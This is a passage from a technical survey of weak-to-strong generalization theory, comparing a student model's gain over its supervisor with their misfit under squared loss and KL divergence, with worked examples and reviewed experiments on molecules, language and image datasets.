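Dropping the supervisor's error and using only the misfit would not solve the problem. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the student can represent $u$ but not $v$. One supervisor outputs $u+v$ and the other outputs $-u+v$. Their students output $u$ and $-u$, and both have a misfit of 1. If the target is $u$, both students also have a gain of 1, as the theorem predicts, but the first has an error of 0 and the second has an error of 4. If the target is $-u$, the errors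 are swapped. Misfit therefore gives each student's gain correctly, but we can't tell from it which student to use. Li and Cai prove more generally that even when unlabelled data reveal every gain, the best choice of supervisors can remain unknown.

Charikar and colleagues ask how to obtain supervisors that produce large misfits, since a large misfit should mean a large gain. But a very poor supervisor also leaves more room for improvement. Li and Cai prove that choosing supervisors to maximise the gain can produce a student arbitrarily worse than the best available one.

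The rule could still help someone who knows the supervisors' errors but has no labels. For example, the supervisor might be a cheap laboratory test whose manufacturer has measured its average error against a more expensive one. If the new samples resemble those in the manufacturer's study, a developer could train a student on the cheap test's results, measure the misfit on unlabelled samples, and predict the student's error without running the expensive test. The rule would also help if several supervisors were known to be equally accurate. The student with the largest misfit would then be the best choice, because the supervisors' errors would cancel out of the comparison. Both uses require the gain to match the misfit about as well as it did on Lipop.

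In other situations, it may be better to collect a small number of true labels. Li and Cai analyse a developer who combines $k$ supervisors, using $n$ true labels to choose a weight for each. The student learns linearly, as with a head on a frozen representation. The expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to $(k-1)/n$. This bound doesn't grow with the number of features in the student's representation, so choosing between students can require far fewer labels than training one.

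### Later regression experiments

Later studies have used similar regression tasks, but mostly to measure other things. Xue and colleagues came closest to repeating the molecular experiment, using MolBERT and the same three datasets with many more supervisors. They found a strong correlation between each student's error and a measure of overlap between the student's and supervisor's representations. They didn't compare the gain with the misfit, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the molecular tables.

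Two other studies used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with people's ages. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) used labels from smaller image models called ResNets to train a head on the frozen features of CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. They reported the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) paired a small ResNet with a CLIP student on the same task, again with linear heads, to study how many dimensions of a representation matter for a task. Mulgund and Pabbaraju did examine gain and misfit again, adapting the synthetic design described above to classification.

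*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* includes an early-stopped student for which we can work out how gain and misfit change during training. The student's supervisor is the best fit to the target that a network of limited width allows. Suppose the target has a mean square of 1 and the supervisor's error is 0.1. Because the supervisor is a least-squares fit, its output is 0.9 times the target plus an unrelated part with a mean square of 0.09.

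The student begins by outputting zero. Its error is then 1 and its misfit is 0.9, so its gain is −0.9, far below the diagonal. In the most favourable case, it learns the part that resembles the target before it learns the rest, and so reaches an output of 0.9 times the target. Its error is then 0.01, and the gain and the misfit are both 0.09. If training continues until the student copies its supervisor, the gain and the misfit both fall to zero. The gain equals the misfit at the best stopping point and at the end, but not at the start, when the misfit is large only because the student hasn't learned anything yet.

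## When the student cannot represent the target, or has too little data

Two of the theorem's conditions could have failed in the molecular experiments. MolBERT's representation may lack information that affects how well a molecule dissolves, and each head learned from a limited number of molecules. Either problem can make the gain differ from the misfit and can leave the student less accurate than its supervisor.

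### The part of the target that the student misses

Take an unrestricted linear head that fits the weak labels as well as possible over the whole population. Let $q=w-s$ be the part of the weak labels that this student cannot absorb, so the misfit is the average of $q^2$. As in least-squares regression, $q$ is orthogonal to everything the head can express, including the student's own output. The cross term therefore reduces to $-2\,\mathbb{E}[fq]$, and

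$$\text{gain}=\text{misfit}-2\,\mathbb{E}[fq].$$

A realizable target is also orthogonal to $q$, so the gain equals the misfit again. If the target is not realizable, we can split it into the closest function that some head can compute from the student's representation and a remainder $f_\perp$ that no head can compute. Only the remainder affects $\mathbb{E}[fq]$. The mean square of $f_\perp$ is the representation floor.

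The earlier example with three inputs shows how much the remainder can matter. The weak labels were 2, 0 and 2, and the student, which had to output 0 on the third input, gave 2, 0 and 0. All of these stay the same here, as do the target's values of 2 and 1 on the first two inputs. Only the target's value on the third input changes. The errors are again sums of squares.

| Target on input 3 | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
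|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −4 |

The student's and supervisor's predictions are the same in all four rows, so the misfit is always 4. If the true value on the third input is 2, the supervisor was right and the student had to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the true value is −1, the supervisor was wrong by 3 and the student is wrong by only 1, so the gain exceeds the misfit.

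### Why the floor counts twice

Let $e_\perp$ be the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express. The student removes this error but also loses $f_\perp$, the part of the truth that it cannot express. Li and Cai prove that the gain is the difference between the two:

$$\text{gain}=\mathbb{E}[e_\perp^2]-\text{floor}.$$

The misfit is the average of $(f_\perp+e_\perp)^2$. If the supervisor's errors are uncorrelated with the unrepresentable part of the target, this is $\mathbb{E}[e_\perp^2]$ plus the floor, and so

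$$\text{gain}=\text{misfit}-2\times\text{floor}.$$

The floor is subtracted from the misfit twice, once because some of the misfit is disagreement with correct labels, and again because the student's own error includes the floor.

This relation holds on average but can be far off for a single supervisor. Suppose the target on the third input is 1 and the weak label there is equally likely to be 4 or −2. The supervisor is off by 3 either way and the student outputs 0, so the gain is $9-1=8$. The misfit is 16 when the label is 4 and 4 when it is −2. The average misfit is 10, and subtracting twice the floor of 1 gives the correct gain of 8.

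Some supervisors break the condition systematically. For example, if a supervisor always outputs half the true value, its error always points in the opposite direction from the target. With a floor of 1, the misfit is 0.25 and the gain is −0.75, whereas subtracting twice the floor from the misfit would give −1.75.

What can we conclude without assuming anything about the correlation? If the floor is at most $A$, Li and Cai prove that the gain can take any value in the range

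$$\text{misfit}\pm 2\sqrt{A\times\text{misfit}}.$$

A positive gain is therefore certain only if the misfit is more than four times the floor $A$. With a misfit of 1, even a floor of 0.01 means the gain can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. This bound agrees with the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ allowance in Theorem 2 of Charikar and colleagues, and it supplies a constant for a linear head with unlimited weak labels.

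### Swapping the student and the supervisor

If the supervisor is perfect, the student cannot improve on it and does worse if it fails to copy it exactly. The misfit then equals the floor, and the gain is minus the floor. Charikar and colleagues tested something close to this case by reversing the roles in two of their synthetic settings. In the pretrained setting, the eight-layer network became the supervisor and the two-layer network became the student. In the perturbed setting, they added less noise to the supervisor's weights than to the student's.

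The resulting plots mirrored the originals, with the points close to a falling diagonal where the gain equals minus the misfit. The supervisors could now represent the targets well, so their labels were nearly true, and most of what the students failed to copy was correct.

For uncorrelated errors, the two formulas above put the original and reversed runs on one scale:

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{misfit}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_\perp^2]-\text{floor}}{\mathbb{E}[e_\perp^2]+\text{floor}}.$$

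The ratio is 1 when the student can represent the whole target, and −1 when it removes no error. It is 0 when the student loses as much of the truth as it removes of the error. The synthetic runs were near the extremes, but a real pair of models could be anywhere between them.

In another run, Charikar and colleagues restored the original roles and cut the data from which both networks learned their representations from 20,000 examples (10 practice tasks with 2,000 each) to 1,250 (5 tasks with 250 each). The heads still had 2,000 labels each, so weak labels were no scarcer than before. The plot again showed the falling trend, even though the student was the eight-layer network.

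They inferred from the trend in the plot that the simpler network had learned the better representation from so little data, and concluded that the model with the better representation should count as the strong one. A more direct test would be to train a head on true labels for each network and compare the two floors. Someone who assumed that the larger network was better and relied only on the misfit would have mistaken a loss for a gain.

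### Two targets with the same evidence

In the earlier coin-flip example, the supervisor outputs $2u+z+v$, the student outputs $2u+z$, and the target is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its negative. The misfit and the floor are both 1, so the range above runs from −1 to 3, and the gains for the two targets are its endpoints.

Li and Cai designed the example so that the problem does not come from the student. If the student trained on true labels, its error would be 1 for either target, well below the supervisor's 3.25 or 11.25. Even with unlimited unlabelled data and as many trained students as they like, the developer cannot tell the two targets apart. Any rule for guessing the sign of the gain will therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

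The full example has a second supervisor, which outputs $-2u+z-v$ and has the opposite gains, 3 for the first target and −1 for the second. Averaging the two supervisors' labels gives $z$, which the student can copy exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. But the student's error is 2.25 for either target, lower than the better supervisor's. A student with no misfit can still be a good choice, since the gain compares it only with the labels it trained on.

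Knowing the supervisor's error would not necessarily help predict the gain. Li and Cai give another example in which the target is either $u+v+2z$ or $u+v-2z$. The supervisor can express only multiples of $u$, and the student only multiples of $u-v+2z$. For both targets, the supervisor's best fit is $u$, its error is 5 and the misfit is $\tfrac56$. The gain is $\tfrac16$ for the first target and $-\tfrac52$ for the second. The rule from the molecular experiments, supervisor's error minus misfit, predicts a student error of about 4.2 for both targets, but the actual error is about 4.8 for the first and 7.5 for the second.

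The gain formula also extends to students that are not exact least-squares fits. Li and Cai cover any student whose output depends linearly on its labels, such as a ridge-trained head with a fixed penalty, or one that starts from zero and takes a fixed number of gradient steps. For these students,

$$\text{gain}=\text{misfit}+2\,\mathbb{E}[sq]-2\,\mathbb{E}[fq].$$

The middle term can be computed without true labels, but leaving it out can reverse the sign of the calculated gain. For example, the student that halves every weak label outputs 1 when the weak label is 2. If the true label is 1, the formula gives $1+2-2=1$, which is the correct gain. Without the middle term, it would give −1.

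### Finding the sign from a few true labels

The only unknown in the formula is $\mathbb{E}[fq]$, a single average, so a developer with a small set of true labels can estimate it. For a least-squares student, the procedure is:

1. Run both models on a large number of unlabelled inputs and compute the misfit.
2. On each labelled input, multiply the true label by the supervisor's output minus the student's.
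3. Average these products, double the result and subtract it from the misfit.

In the coin-flip example, the product is always 0.5 or 1.5 for the first target and −0.5 or −1.5 for the second. A single accurate label is therefore enough to identify the true target and the sign of the gain.

Comparing the two models' errors on that same item could give the wrong answer about which is more accurate. Suppose $u$, $z$ and $v$ are all +1 and the first target is true. The true label is 1.5, the supervisor outputs 4 and the student outputs 3. The student is closer on this item, but its average error is higher than the supervisor's by 1. The procedure avoids this problem because it uses unlabelled data for everything except the one average that depends on the truth.

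Finding the sign of a gain takes more labels when the labels are noisy or the gain is small. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so halving the gain roughly quadruples it. In their calculation, this number does not depend on the size of the student's representation. They also simulated finding the sign for many supervisors at once, with at most a 10 percent chance of any mistake. When the unabsorbed part $q$ was the same for every supervisor, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 supervisors. When the unabsorbed parts were independent, the number needed rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

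Randomly chosen labels can also miss rare kinds of input. If a kind makes up 1 percent of the population, a random set of 100 labels has a 37 percent chance of missing it. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and their theory covers only the squared loss and linear students. We don't yet know how many labels a real pair of language models would need.

### Misfit from too few weak labels

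So far, the student has had unlimited weak labels. With a finite sample, its head differs somewhat from the best fit over the whole population. Let $\nu$ be the mean square of this difference in outputs. It adds $\nu$ to the misfit. If the sampling error is unrelated to the supervisor's mistakes, it also adds $\nu$ to the student's error on average. Together with the condition about uncorrelated errors, this gives an average gain of

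$$\text{misfit}-2\,(\text{floor}+\nu).$$

This kind of misfit is estimation noise. It makes the student differ from its supervisor without making it more accurate.

Dong and colleagues work out how quickly the noise shrinks. In their model, both representations can express the target almost perfectly, and the supervisor's error comes mainly from noise in its own $n$ training labels. The supervisor has $d_w$ useful features and the student has $d_s$, of which $d_{\text{shared}}$ overlap. The supervisor's error is proportional to $d_w/n$, and the student's to

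$$\frac{d_{\text{shared}}}{n}+\frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w-d_{\text{shared}}}{n},$$

where $N$ is the number of weak labels. The student inherits all the noise in the shared features and a fraction $d_s/N$ of the rest.

They illustrate this with a supervisor that identifies a car's make from its design and a student that uses the logo. The supervisor's mistakes in reading the design are almost random with respect to the logo, so they average out over many examples. If the supervisor has 50 features and 500 training labels, its error is 0.1 in units of the label noise. A student with 10 features, 5 of them shared with the supervisor, has an error of 0.019 with 100 weak labels and about 0.011 with 1,000.

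The same fraction helps explain why the points from Charikar and colleagues' synthetic experiments lay so close to the diagonal. Their students had 16 weights and 2,000 weak labels, so estimation noise should have been about 0.8 percent of the misfit. Counting it twice lowers the gain by less than 2 percent, a difference that would be hard to see on a plot.

The molecular shortfalls are harder to explain. The floor depends on the student and the task but not on the supervisor. If it were the only cause, and the supervisors' errors were uncorrelated with what MolBERT missed, every supervisor on a dataset would show the same shortfall. On ESOL the shortfalls ranged from 1.1 to 3.4. Estimation noise probably contributed, especially on FreeSolv, which has about 640 molecules, fewer than the 768 weights in the student's head. The head could therefore in principle fit the weak labels on every training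 molecule exactly. Correlated errors and differences between the three divisions of the data may also have contributed, but the published averages are not enough to separate these causes.

### When a shortage of labels helps

More weak labels reduce estimation noise, but they can also let the student copy more of its supervisor's mistakes. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi isolate this effect by giving both models the same $p$ features and training rule. Each model uses the smallest weights that fit its labels exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels and the student from $m$ weak labels.

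If $m$ is at least $p$, the weak labels determine every weight, so the student copies the supervisor exactly and the misfit and the gain are both zero. If $m$ is smaller, the student learns only the part of the supervisor's weights that its examples determine. The class is convex and contains the target, so the condition that fails is the one about the true minimiser.

When a student has two features and only one weakly labeled example, its gain can be positive or negative depending on the example. Suppose the true weights are $(1,0)$, the supervisor's are $(1,0.5)$, and the features are independent with variance 1. The student learns the smallest weights that fit its example. If the input is $(1,0)$, the weak label is 1 and the student learns the true weights, so the gain and the misfit are both 0.25. If the input is $(1,1)$, the weak label is 1.5 and the student learns $(0.75,0.75)$, because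 the smallest weights divide the label equally between the features. The misfit is then 0.125 and the gain is −0.375.

With many features, the student tends to retain more of the supervisor's weights in directions where the inputs vary a lot. This helps if the other directions contain more of the supervisor's error than of the truth. If all directions have the same variance, the student shrinks truth and error equally and cannot improve on its supervisor.

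Zeinalpour and Najafi ran simulations with 400 features and 200 true labels for the supervisor. The variance of the $i$-th direction was $i^{-\alpha}$, so the variance declines faster when $\alpha$ is larger. The table lists the numbers of weak labels below 400 at which the student did better than its supervisor on average.

| $\alpha$ | Variance of the noise in the true labels | Weak labels with a positive gain |
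|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | more than about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | more than about 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, or more than about 29 |

With too few labels, the student usually loses too much of the target to improve on the supervisor. But when noisier true labels make the supervisor worse, the student can benefit even from discarding most of what the supervisor learned. In every row, the gain disappears as the number of weak labels approaches 400. Zeinalpour and Najafi compare this with a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

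In their second model, the target depends on 20 of 400 input coordinates, the supervisor has 16 random features, and the student has 320. The supervisor has unlimited true labels, so its error comes only from its narrow representation. For these values, their formulas give a positive gain between about 45 and 143 weak labels, a negative gain between about 143 and 649, and a positive gain above that. Their simulations matched the predictions closely except near 320 labels, where the results varied widely.

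Below 320 labels, the filtering comes from the shortage of data, and too many labels weaken it. Near 320, the student has about as many labels as weights. It can only just fit them all, and doing so may require very large weights, which produce large errors on new inputs. The misfit there is mostly estimation noise. With far more than 320, additional weak labels only help, because that noise fades and the filtering comes from the student's 320 features, which cannot reproduce every function of 400 coordinates.

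A penalty on large weights can filter out the supervisor's errors even when the student has plenty of labels. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student trained with a ridge penalty improves on a supervisor whose own penalty was too weak, because the student's penalty supplies the missing shrinkage. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves a stronger result for supervisors whose error comes mainly from the randomness of their training rather than from systematic bias. A suitable penalty can always make the student's error fall faster than the supervisor's as data and model size grow. But when the weak labels are already correct, as they can be for the student that halves them, shrinkage creates misfit and makes the student less accurate than its supervisor.

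## Classification with trained heads

In classification, the models output probabilities, and experimenters usually measure error by cross-entropy. The link between gain and misfit carries over if misfit is measured as the reverse KL divergence, which puts the student's output first. Standard training minimises the forward divergence, which puts the supervisor's output first. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore changed both the training loss and the student's head to test the prediction. On real data, they found that misfit and loss gain rose together, but misfit was consistently larger.

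### The relation for cross-entropy

For a yes-or-no question, let $w$, $s$ and $f$ be the probabilities of "yes" according to the supervisor, the student and the truth. The reverse KL misfit is the average over inputs of

$$\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)=s\log\frac{s}{w}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-w}.$$

The KL divergence and the squared loss are both Bregman divergences. Each member of this family comes from a curve $\psi$ that bends upwards everywhere. The divergence between $x$ and $y$ is the height of the curve at $x$ above the straight line that touches it at $y$:

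$$D(x,y)=\psi(x)-\psi(y)-\psi'(y)(x-y).$$

The curve $x^2$ gives the squared difference, and $p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ gives the KL divergence. Every member of the family satisfies the identity

$$D(f,w)-D(f,s)=D(s,w)+(f-s)\big(\psi'(s)-\psi'(w)\big).$$

The left side is the gain on one input, and the right side contains the misfit and a cross term. For the squared loss, $\psi'(x)$ is $2x$, which gives the same cross term as before. For the KL divergence, $\psi'(p)$ is the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the cross term is the student's remaining error multiplied by the change in logit from supervisor to student. Measuring the two models' errors by cross-entropy gives the same gain, because this adds the entropy of the true label to both errors.

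The relation also holds for more than two classes. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, show that the gain is exactly $\mathbb{E}\sum_j f_j\log(s_j/w_j)$, where $j$ runs over the classes. The reverse KL misfit is the same expression with $s_j$ in place of $f_j$, so

$$\text{gain}-\text{misfit}=\mathbb{E}\sum_j (f_j-s_j)\log\frac{s_j}{w_j}.$$

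Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on one input and the student gives it 0.8. The gain depends on whether "yes" is correct, but the misfit is about 0.092 either way.

| True probability of "yes" | Misfit | Cross term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.092 | 0.098 | 0.190 |
| 0.8 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.092 |
| 0.7 | 0.092 | −0.098 | −0.007 |

If the true probability is 0.9, the student has moved in the right direction but not far enough. If it is 0.7, the student has gone too far and is now as far from the truth as its supervisor. The KL divergence is slightly larger for an error near 1 than for an equal error near 0.5.

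Most test sets record only "yes" or "no" for each item, not a probability, but this doesn't change the average gain. In the example, the student gains 0.288 on an item whose recorded answer is "yes" and loses 0.693 on one whose answer is "no". If 90 percent of such items are "yes", the average gain is 0.190, as in the first row of the table. The target in this theory is therefore the probability of each answer given the input, which can be between 0 and 1 even when every recorded label is definite.

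### Why the student's output comes first

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem has the same three conditions as the one for squared loss, except that the student must minimise reverse KL. The loss gain is then at least the reverse KL misfit. Yao and colleagues proved the same result independently.

The proof again moves the student a small fraction of the way towards the target. The rate at which this changes the reverse KL misfit is

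$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j(f_j-s_j)\log\frac{s_j}{w_j},$$

which is exactly the cross term. As with the squared loss, it cannot be negative at the minimum. With forward KL the rate of change is $-\mathbb{E}\sum_j(f_j-s_j)\,w_j/s_j$ instead. Reaching the minimum then restricts a different quantity, so the cross term can be negative.

For example, if a student must give the same probability of "yes" on two equally common inputs with weak labels of 0.9 and 0.5, standard training gives the ordinary average, 0.7. Reverse KL averages the logits instead, which gives 0.75 because the more confident label has more influence. In the table, the true probability is the same on both inputs, and each misfit is measured with the same direction of KL as the training.

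| Training loss | Student's output | Misfit | Gain if the truth is 0.9 | Gain if the truth is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.068 | 0.168 |
| Reverse KL | 0.75 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

When the student is trained with reverse KL, its gain exactly equals its misfit, whatever the ground truth is. With standard training, the gain depends on the ground truth and can be smaller than the misfit.

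Standard training still cannot make the student worse than its supervisor under the same conditions. At the minimum of the forward KL, the rate of change above cannot be negative, which means that $\mathbb{E}\sum_j f_jw_j/s_j$ is at most 1. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so

$$\text{gain}=-\mathbb{E}\sum_j f_j\log\frac{w_j}{s_j}\ge-\log\,\mathbb{E}\sum_j f_j\frac{w_j}{s_j}\ge 0.$$

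If the class is convex and contains the target, the student does at least as well as its supervisor with either loss. Only the guarantee that the gain is at least as large as the misfit requires reverse KL.

Yao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gain that requires no condition on the student's class. If no model outputs a probability below $\gamma$, the gain is at most $\sqrt2/\gamma$ times the square root of the misfit, for either direction of KL divergence. They set $\gamma$ to 0.001 in their experiments, so the multiplier is about 1,414. A misfit of 0.01 would then allow a gain of up to 141, although no cross-entropy can exceed 6.9 when every probability is at least 0.001. In practice, the bound is too loose to show more than that a student with no misfit has no gain.

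Their finite-sample version of the theorem subtracts one allowance for the representation floor and two for sampling error. The sampling allowances shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, faster than the fourth-root terms in the squared-loss theorem. However, the proof has a gap. It treats a set of log-ratios as small because their weighted average is small, but some are positive and others negative, so they could cancel in the average. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the square root of the KL divergence, repairs this step but brings back the fourth roots.

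### From one logistic head to many

An ordinary classification head does not satisfy the convexity condition. For yes-or-no questions, it passes a weighted sum through the sigmoid, and the average of two such heads is usually not another such head. Suppose one head always outputs 0.5 and another's output approaches 1 as some feature grows. Their average levels off at 0.75, but a single head that responds to the feature cannot level off there, because its weighted sum keeps growing.

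Mulgund and Pabbaraju's remedy is to put $k$ heads on the same frozen representation and have the student output a weighted average of their probabilities. Training sets both the heads and their weights in the average. With enough heads, the student can produce every weighted average of single heads, so its class is convex. The class still contains the target if some single head matches it.

Matching every possible average exactly could take one more head than there are inputs, which is far too many. To use fewer, the proof starts from any average of many heads and draws $k$ of them at random, with probabilities equal to their shares in the average. The plain average of the $k$ draws is close to the original, and at least one such set of $k$ heads raises the misfit by no more than an amount proportional to $1/k$. As with the squared loss, an excess in the student's loss can affect the gain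 in proportion to its square root. The gain can therefore fall below the misfit by an amount of order $1/\sqrt k$, or $\sqrt{c/k}$ with $c$ classes. The proof also requires that the heads' probabilities stay away from zero, which a penalty on large weights can ensure.

The constants in the proof are large. If no head gives any class a probability below 0.1, then with two classes and 100 heads the proof allows the gain to be about 2.3 less than the misfit. A supervisor that always gives both classes a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so with 100 heads the proof doesn't guarantee any gain. Reducing that shortfall to 0.1 would take about 50,000 heads.

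Mulgund and Pabbaraju found much closer agreement than this in their experiments and ask whether a better proof could explain it. Part of the explanation is probably the same as for regression heads with curved outputs, where the cross term is nearly zero if the student is already close to the truth.

The remedy also makes training harder. Standard cross-entropy with one logistic head has no false minima, so gradient descent can find the best fit. Reverse KL can have false minima, so training can stop at a worse solution. The theorem covers only students that come close to the true minimum.

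A single logistic head with standard training does satisfy a different version of the relation. The head's weighted sums form a convex class even though its probabilities do not. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's general theorem covers any Bregman divergence, and their list of examples includes one that measures the distance between two logits by the forward KL between the corresponding probabilities. Applied to it, the theorem gives

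$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,f)-\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,f)\ge\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s).$$

The right side is the misfit that standard training minimises. The left side is also a gain, but each error takes the truth as its second argument. In the example with two inputs and a true probability of 0.9, this reversed gain is 0.102, equal to the forward misfit, while the ordinary gain is 0.068. The reversed error is infinite whenever the recorded answer is a definite "yes" or "no" and the model is less than certain, so an experimenter cannot calculate it on an ordinary test set.

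### Results on synthetic and real tasks

For their synthetic tests, Mulgund and Pabbaraju adapted the pretrained setting from the regression experiments. In each of 100 new tasks, the models predicted the probabilities of 2, 10, 50 or 100 classes, and the student's 100 heads were trained on 2,000 weak labels.

When they plotted gain against misfit, the points lay close to the diagonal for each number of classes, with more scatter at 100 classes. They relate the scatter to the error term $\sqrt{c/k}$, which rises from 0.14 with two classes to 1 with 100. Harder training may also contribute, because a student with 100 heads has 1,600 weights for two classes and 158,400 for 100 classes, but only 2,000 labelled inputs in both cases.

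The first real tasks used four language datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a story) and Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews). The smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor, and GPT-2 medium, large and XL were the students. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained only heads. They gave each student 100 heads, penalized large weights, and averaged each student's results over 10 random starting points.

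Every student had a lower test loss than the supervisor. On all four datasets, moving from the medium to the large to the XL student raised the misfit and lowered the test loss. The supervisor was the same throughout, so a lower test loss means a larger gain.

The image experiments had the same design. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, two later models pretrained without labels. On both CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), the student with the larger misfit again had the lower test loss. The ViT-B/8 student was also more accurate on ImageNet than the one Burns and colleagues trained with a single head and standard cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju changed both the loss and the number of heads, so this comparison does not show which change helped.

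The pattern is consistent but rests on few models, with three students for each language dataset and two for each image dataset. The 10 runs per student vary the starting point but not the representations or supervisors. If three students were ranked at random, misfit and gain would rise together one time in six, so agreement on four datasets is unlikely to be chance. However, the same three models appear each time, and ranking them by size would give the same order. These results don't show whether misfit would still track the gain among students of equal size.

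Under the theorem, the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term, but on the real datasets the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju describe the gain as directly proportional to the misfit, but two or three students per dataset are too few to distinguish proportionality from a general upward trend.

To see how much of the shortfall came from the lack of convexity, they trained the largest student on each dataset with 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. Adding heads narrowed the gap between misfit and gain on every dataset except ImageNet, with diminishing returns. They suspect that 100 heads are too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The error term for ImageNet is about 22 times as large as for a yes-or-no task with the same number of heads.

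An error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$ would be ten times smaller with 100 heads than with one. The shortfall instead levelled off, so something other than convexity must account for much of the remaining shortfall. The initial decrease could also have come from a lower misfit, because more heads let the student fit the weak labels more closely. The shortfall can therefore shrink even if the gain stays the same.

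### Scoring against the best student

Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the remaining shortfall to the representation floor. When they trained the students' heads on true labels, a substantial test loss remained. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the heads could not represent the target, because some of the loss could come from a limited number of training labels or from ambiguous questions, on which even the correct probabilities would have a positive cross-entropy. The penalty on large weights may also contribute to the shortfall, since it pulls the student's predictions towards 0.5 even when a confident weak label is right.

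To test their explanation, they replaced the true labels with a new target. For each student model, this target was the predictions of the best version trained on true labels. They then measured the supervisor's and the student's losses against these predictions. The student can represent the new target by construction, so realizability holds. On a single plot of all the language and image datasets, the points moved closer to the diagonal.

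If $r$ is the output of the best student, the change of target alters the gain by

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j(r_j-f_j)\log\frac{s_j}{w_j}$$

and leaves the misfit the same. The improved agreement therefore places much of the shortfall in the difference between the truth and the best student's predictions. It also suggests that the other conditions held reasonably well. If training had stopped far from the minimum, or if 100 heads had been far too few, the points could have stayed well below the diagonal even with a target the student could express.

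The check doesn't measure whether the student has become better at the task, because it treats the best student's mistakes as correct answers. Suppose the true answer to a question is "no", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the student and the best student both give it 0.9. The gain is 0.37 when measured against the best student's prediction, exactly equal to the misfit, but −1.61 when measured against the truth.

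The comparison also partly builds in the agreement between gain and misfit. The new gap between them is $\mathbb{E}\sum_j(r_j-s_j)\log(s_j/w_j)$, which is zero whenever the two students give the same answers. The students share a representation and a type of head, so they may well agree on many items, including some that both get wrong. An overseer without true labels could not run this check, because the best student is trained on them.

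### Synthetic runs with both directions of KL

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by the same group as the reverse KL study, also tested both directions of KL divergence on synthetic data, in a regression problem. Each model assigns one positive number to every input, and the paper scales each model's numbers to add up to 1 over all inputs. The KL divergence then compares how two models spread this fixed total across the inputs. In classification, it would compare how they spread probability across the classes for each input.

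The design was otherwise close to that of the earlier regression experiments, with linear heads and the same three settings. The true network now had 16 layers, and the pretrained models learned from 20 practice tasks. In the perturbed setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for the student and 3 for the supervisor.

With reverse KL, the points clustered around the diagonal in all three settings. The theory predicts this for the realizable setting, because scaled linear functions form a convex class even without averaging heads. As with the squared loss, the pretrained and perturbed settings are more informative.

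With forward KL, the points also generally lay around the diagonal. But Yao and colleagues reversed the order of the KL arguments in the errors as well as in the misfit, plotting $\mathrm{KL}(w\|f)-\mathrm{KL}(s\|f)$ against $\mathrm{KL}(w\|s)$. The result therefore doesn't show that forward misfit predicts the usual cross-entropy gain.

The theorem for forward KL needs an extra assumption. For reverse KL, being at the minimum is enough to determine the sign of the cross term. For forward KL, the cross term contains the logarithm of the target, and replacing it with a linear approximation leaves a remainder that could have either sign. The remainder shrinks with the square of the student's distance from the target, so a student with a good representation should still fall near the diagonal. This probably explains why the forward runs worked about as well as the reverse ones, but it gives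 little reason to expect the same from a student far from the target.

### Matching the average supervisor

Xu and colleagues extended their argument about averages over many training runs to every Bregman divergence, which lets it cover classification. For cross-entropy, their exact relation replaces the supervisor's log-probabilities in the cross term with an average over all the supervisors that could have produced the student. With two classes, the difference between the average gain and the average reverse misfit is

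$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)(\operatorname{logit}s-\overline{\operatorname{logit}w})\big],$$

where the bar marks this average. The difference is zero if the student's logits match the average supervisor's. If two equally likely supervisors give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the student should output 0.75, the same answer that reverse KL produced for one student on two inputs. If the student does not match the average, the gain can fall below the misfit by at most the product of two root-mean-square distances, one from the student's probabilities to the truth and the other from its logits to the average.

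In the ridge regression example, which uses the squared loss, a very large student comes close to this match. Xu and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for cross-entropy, but they have not proved it.

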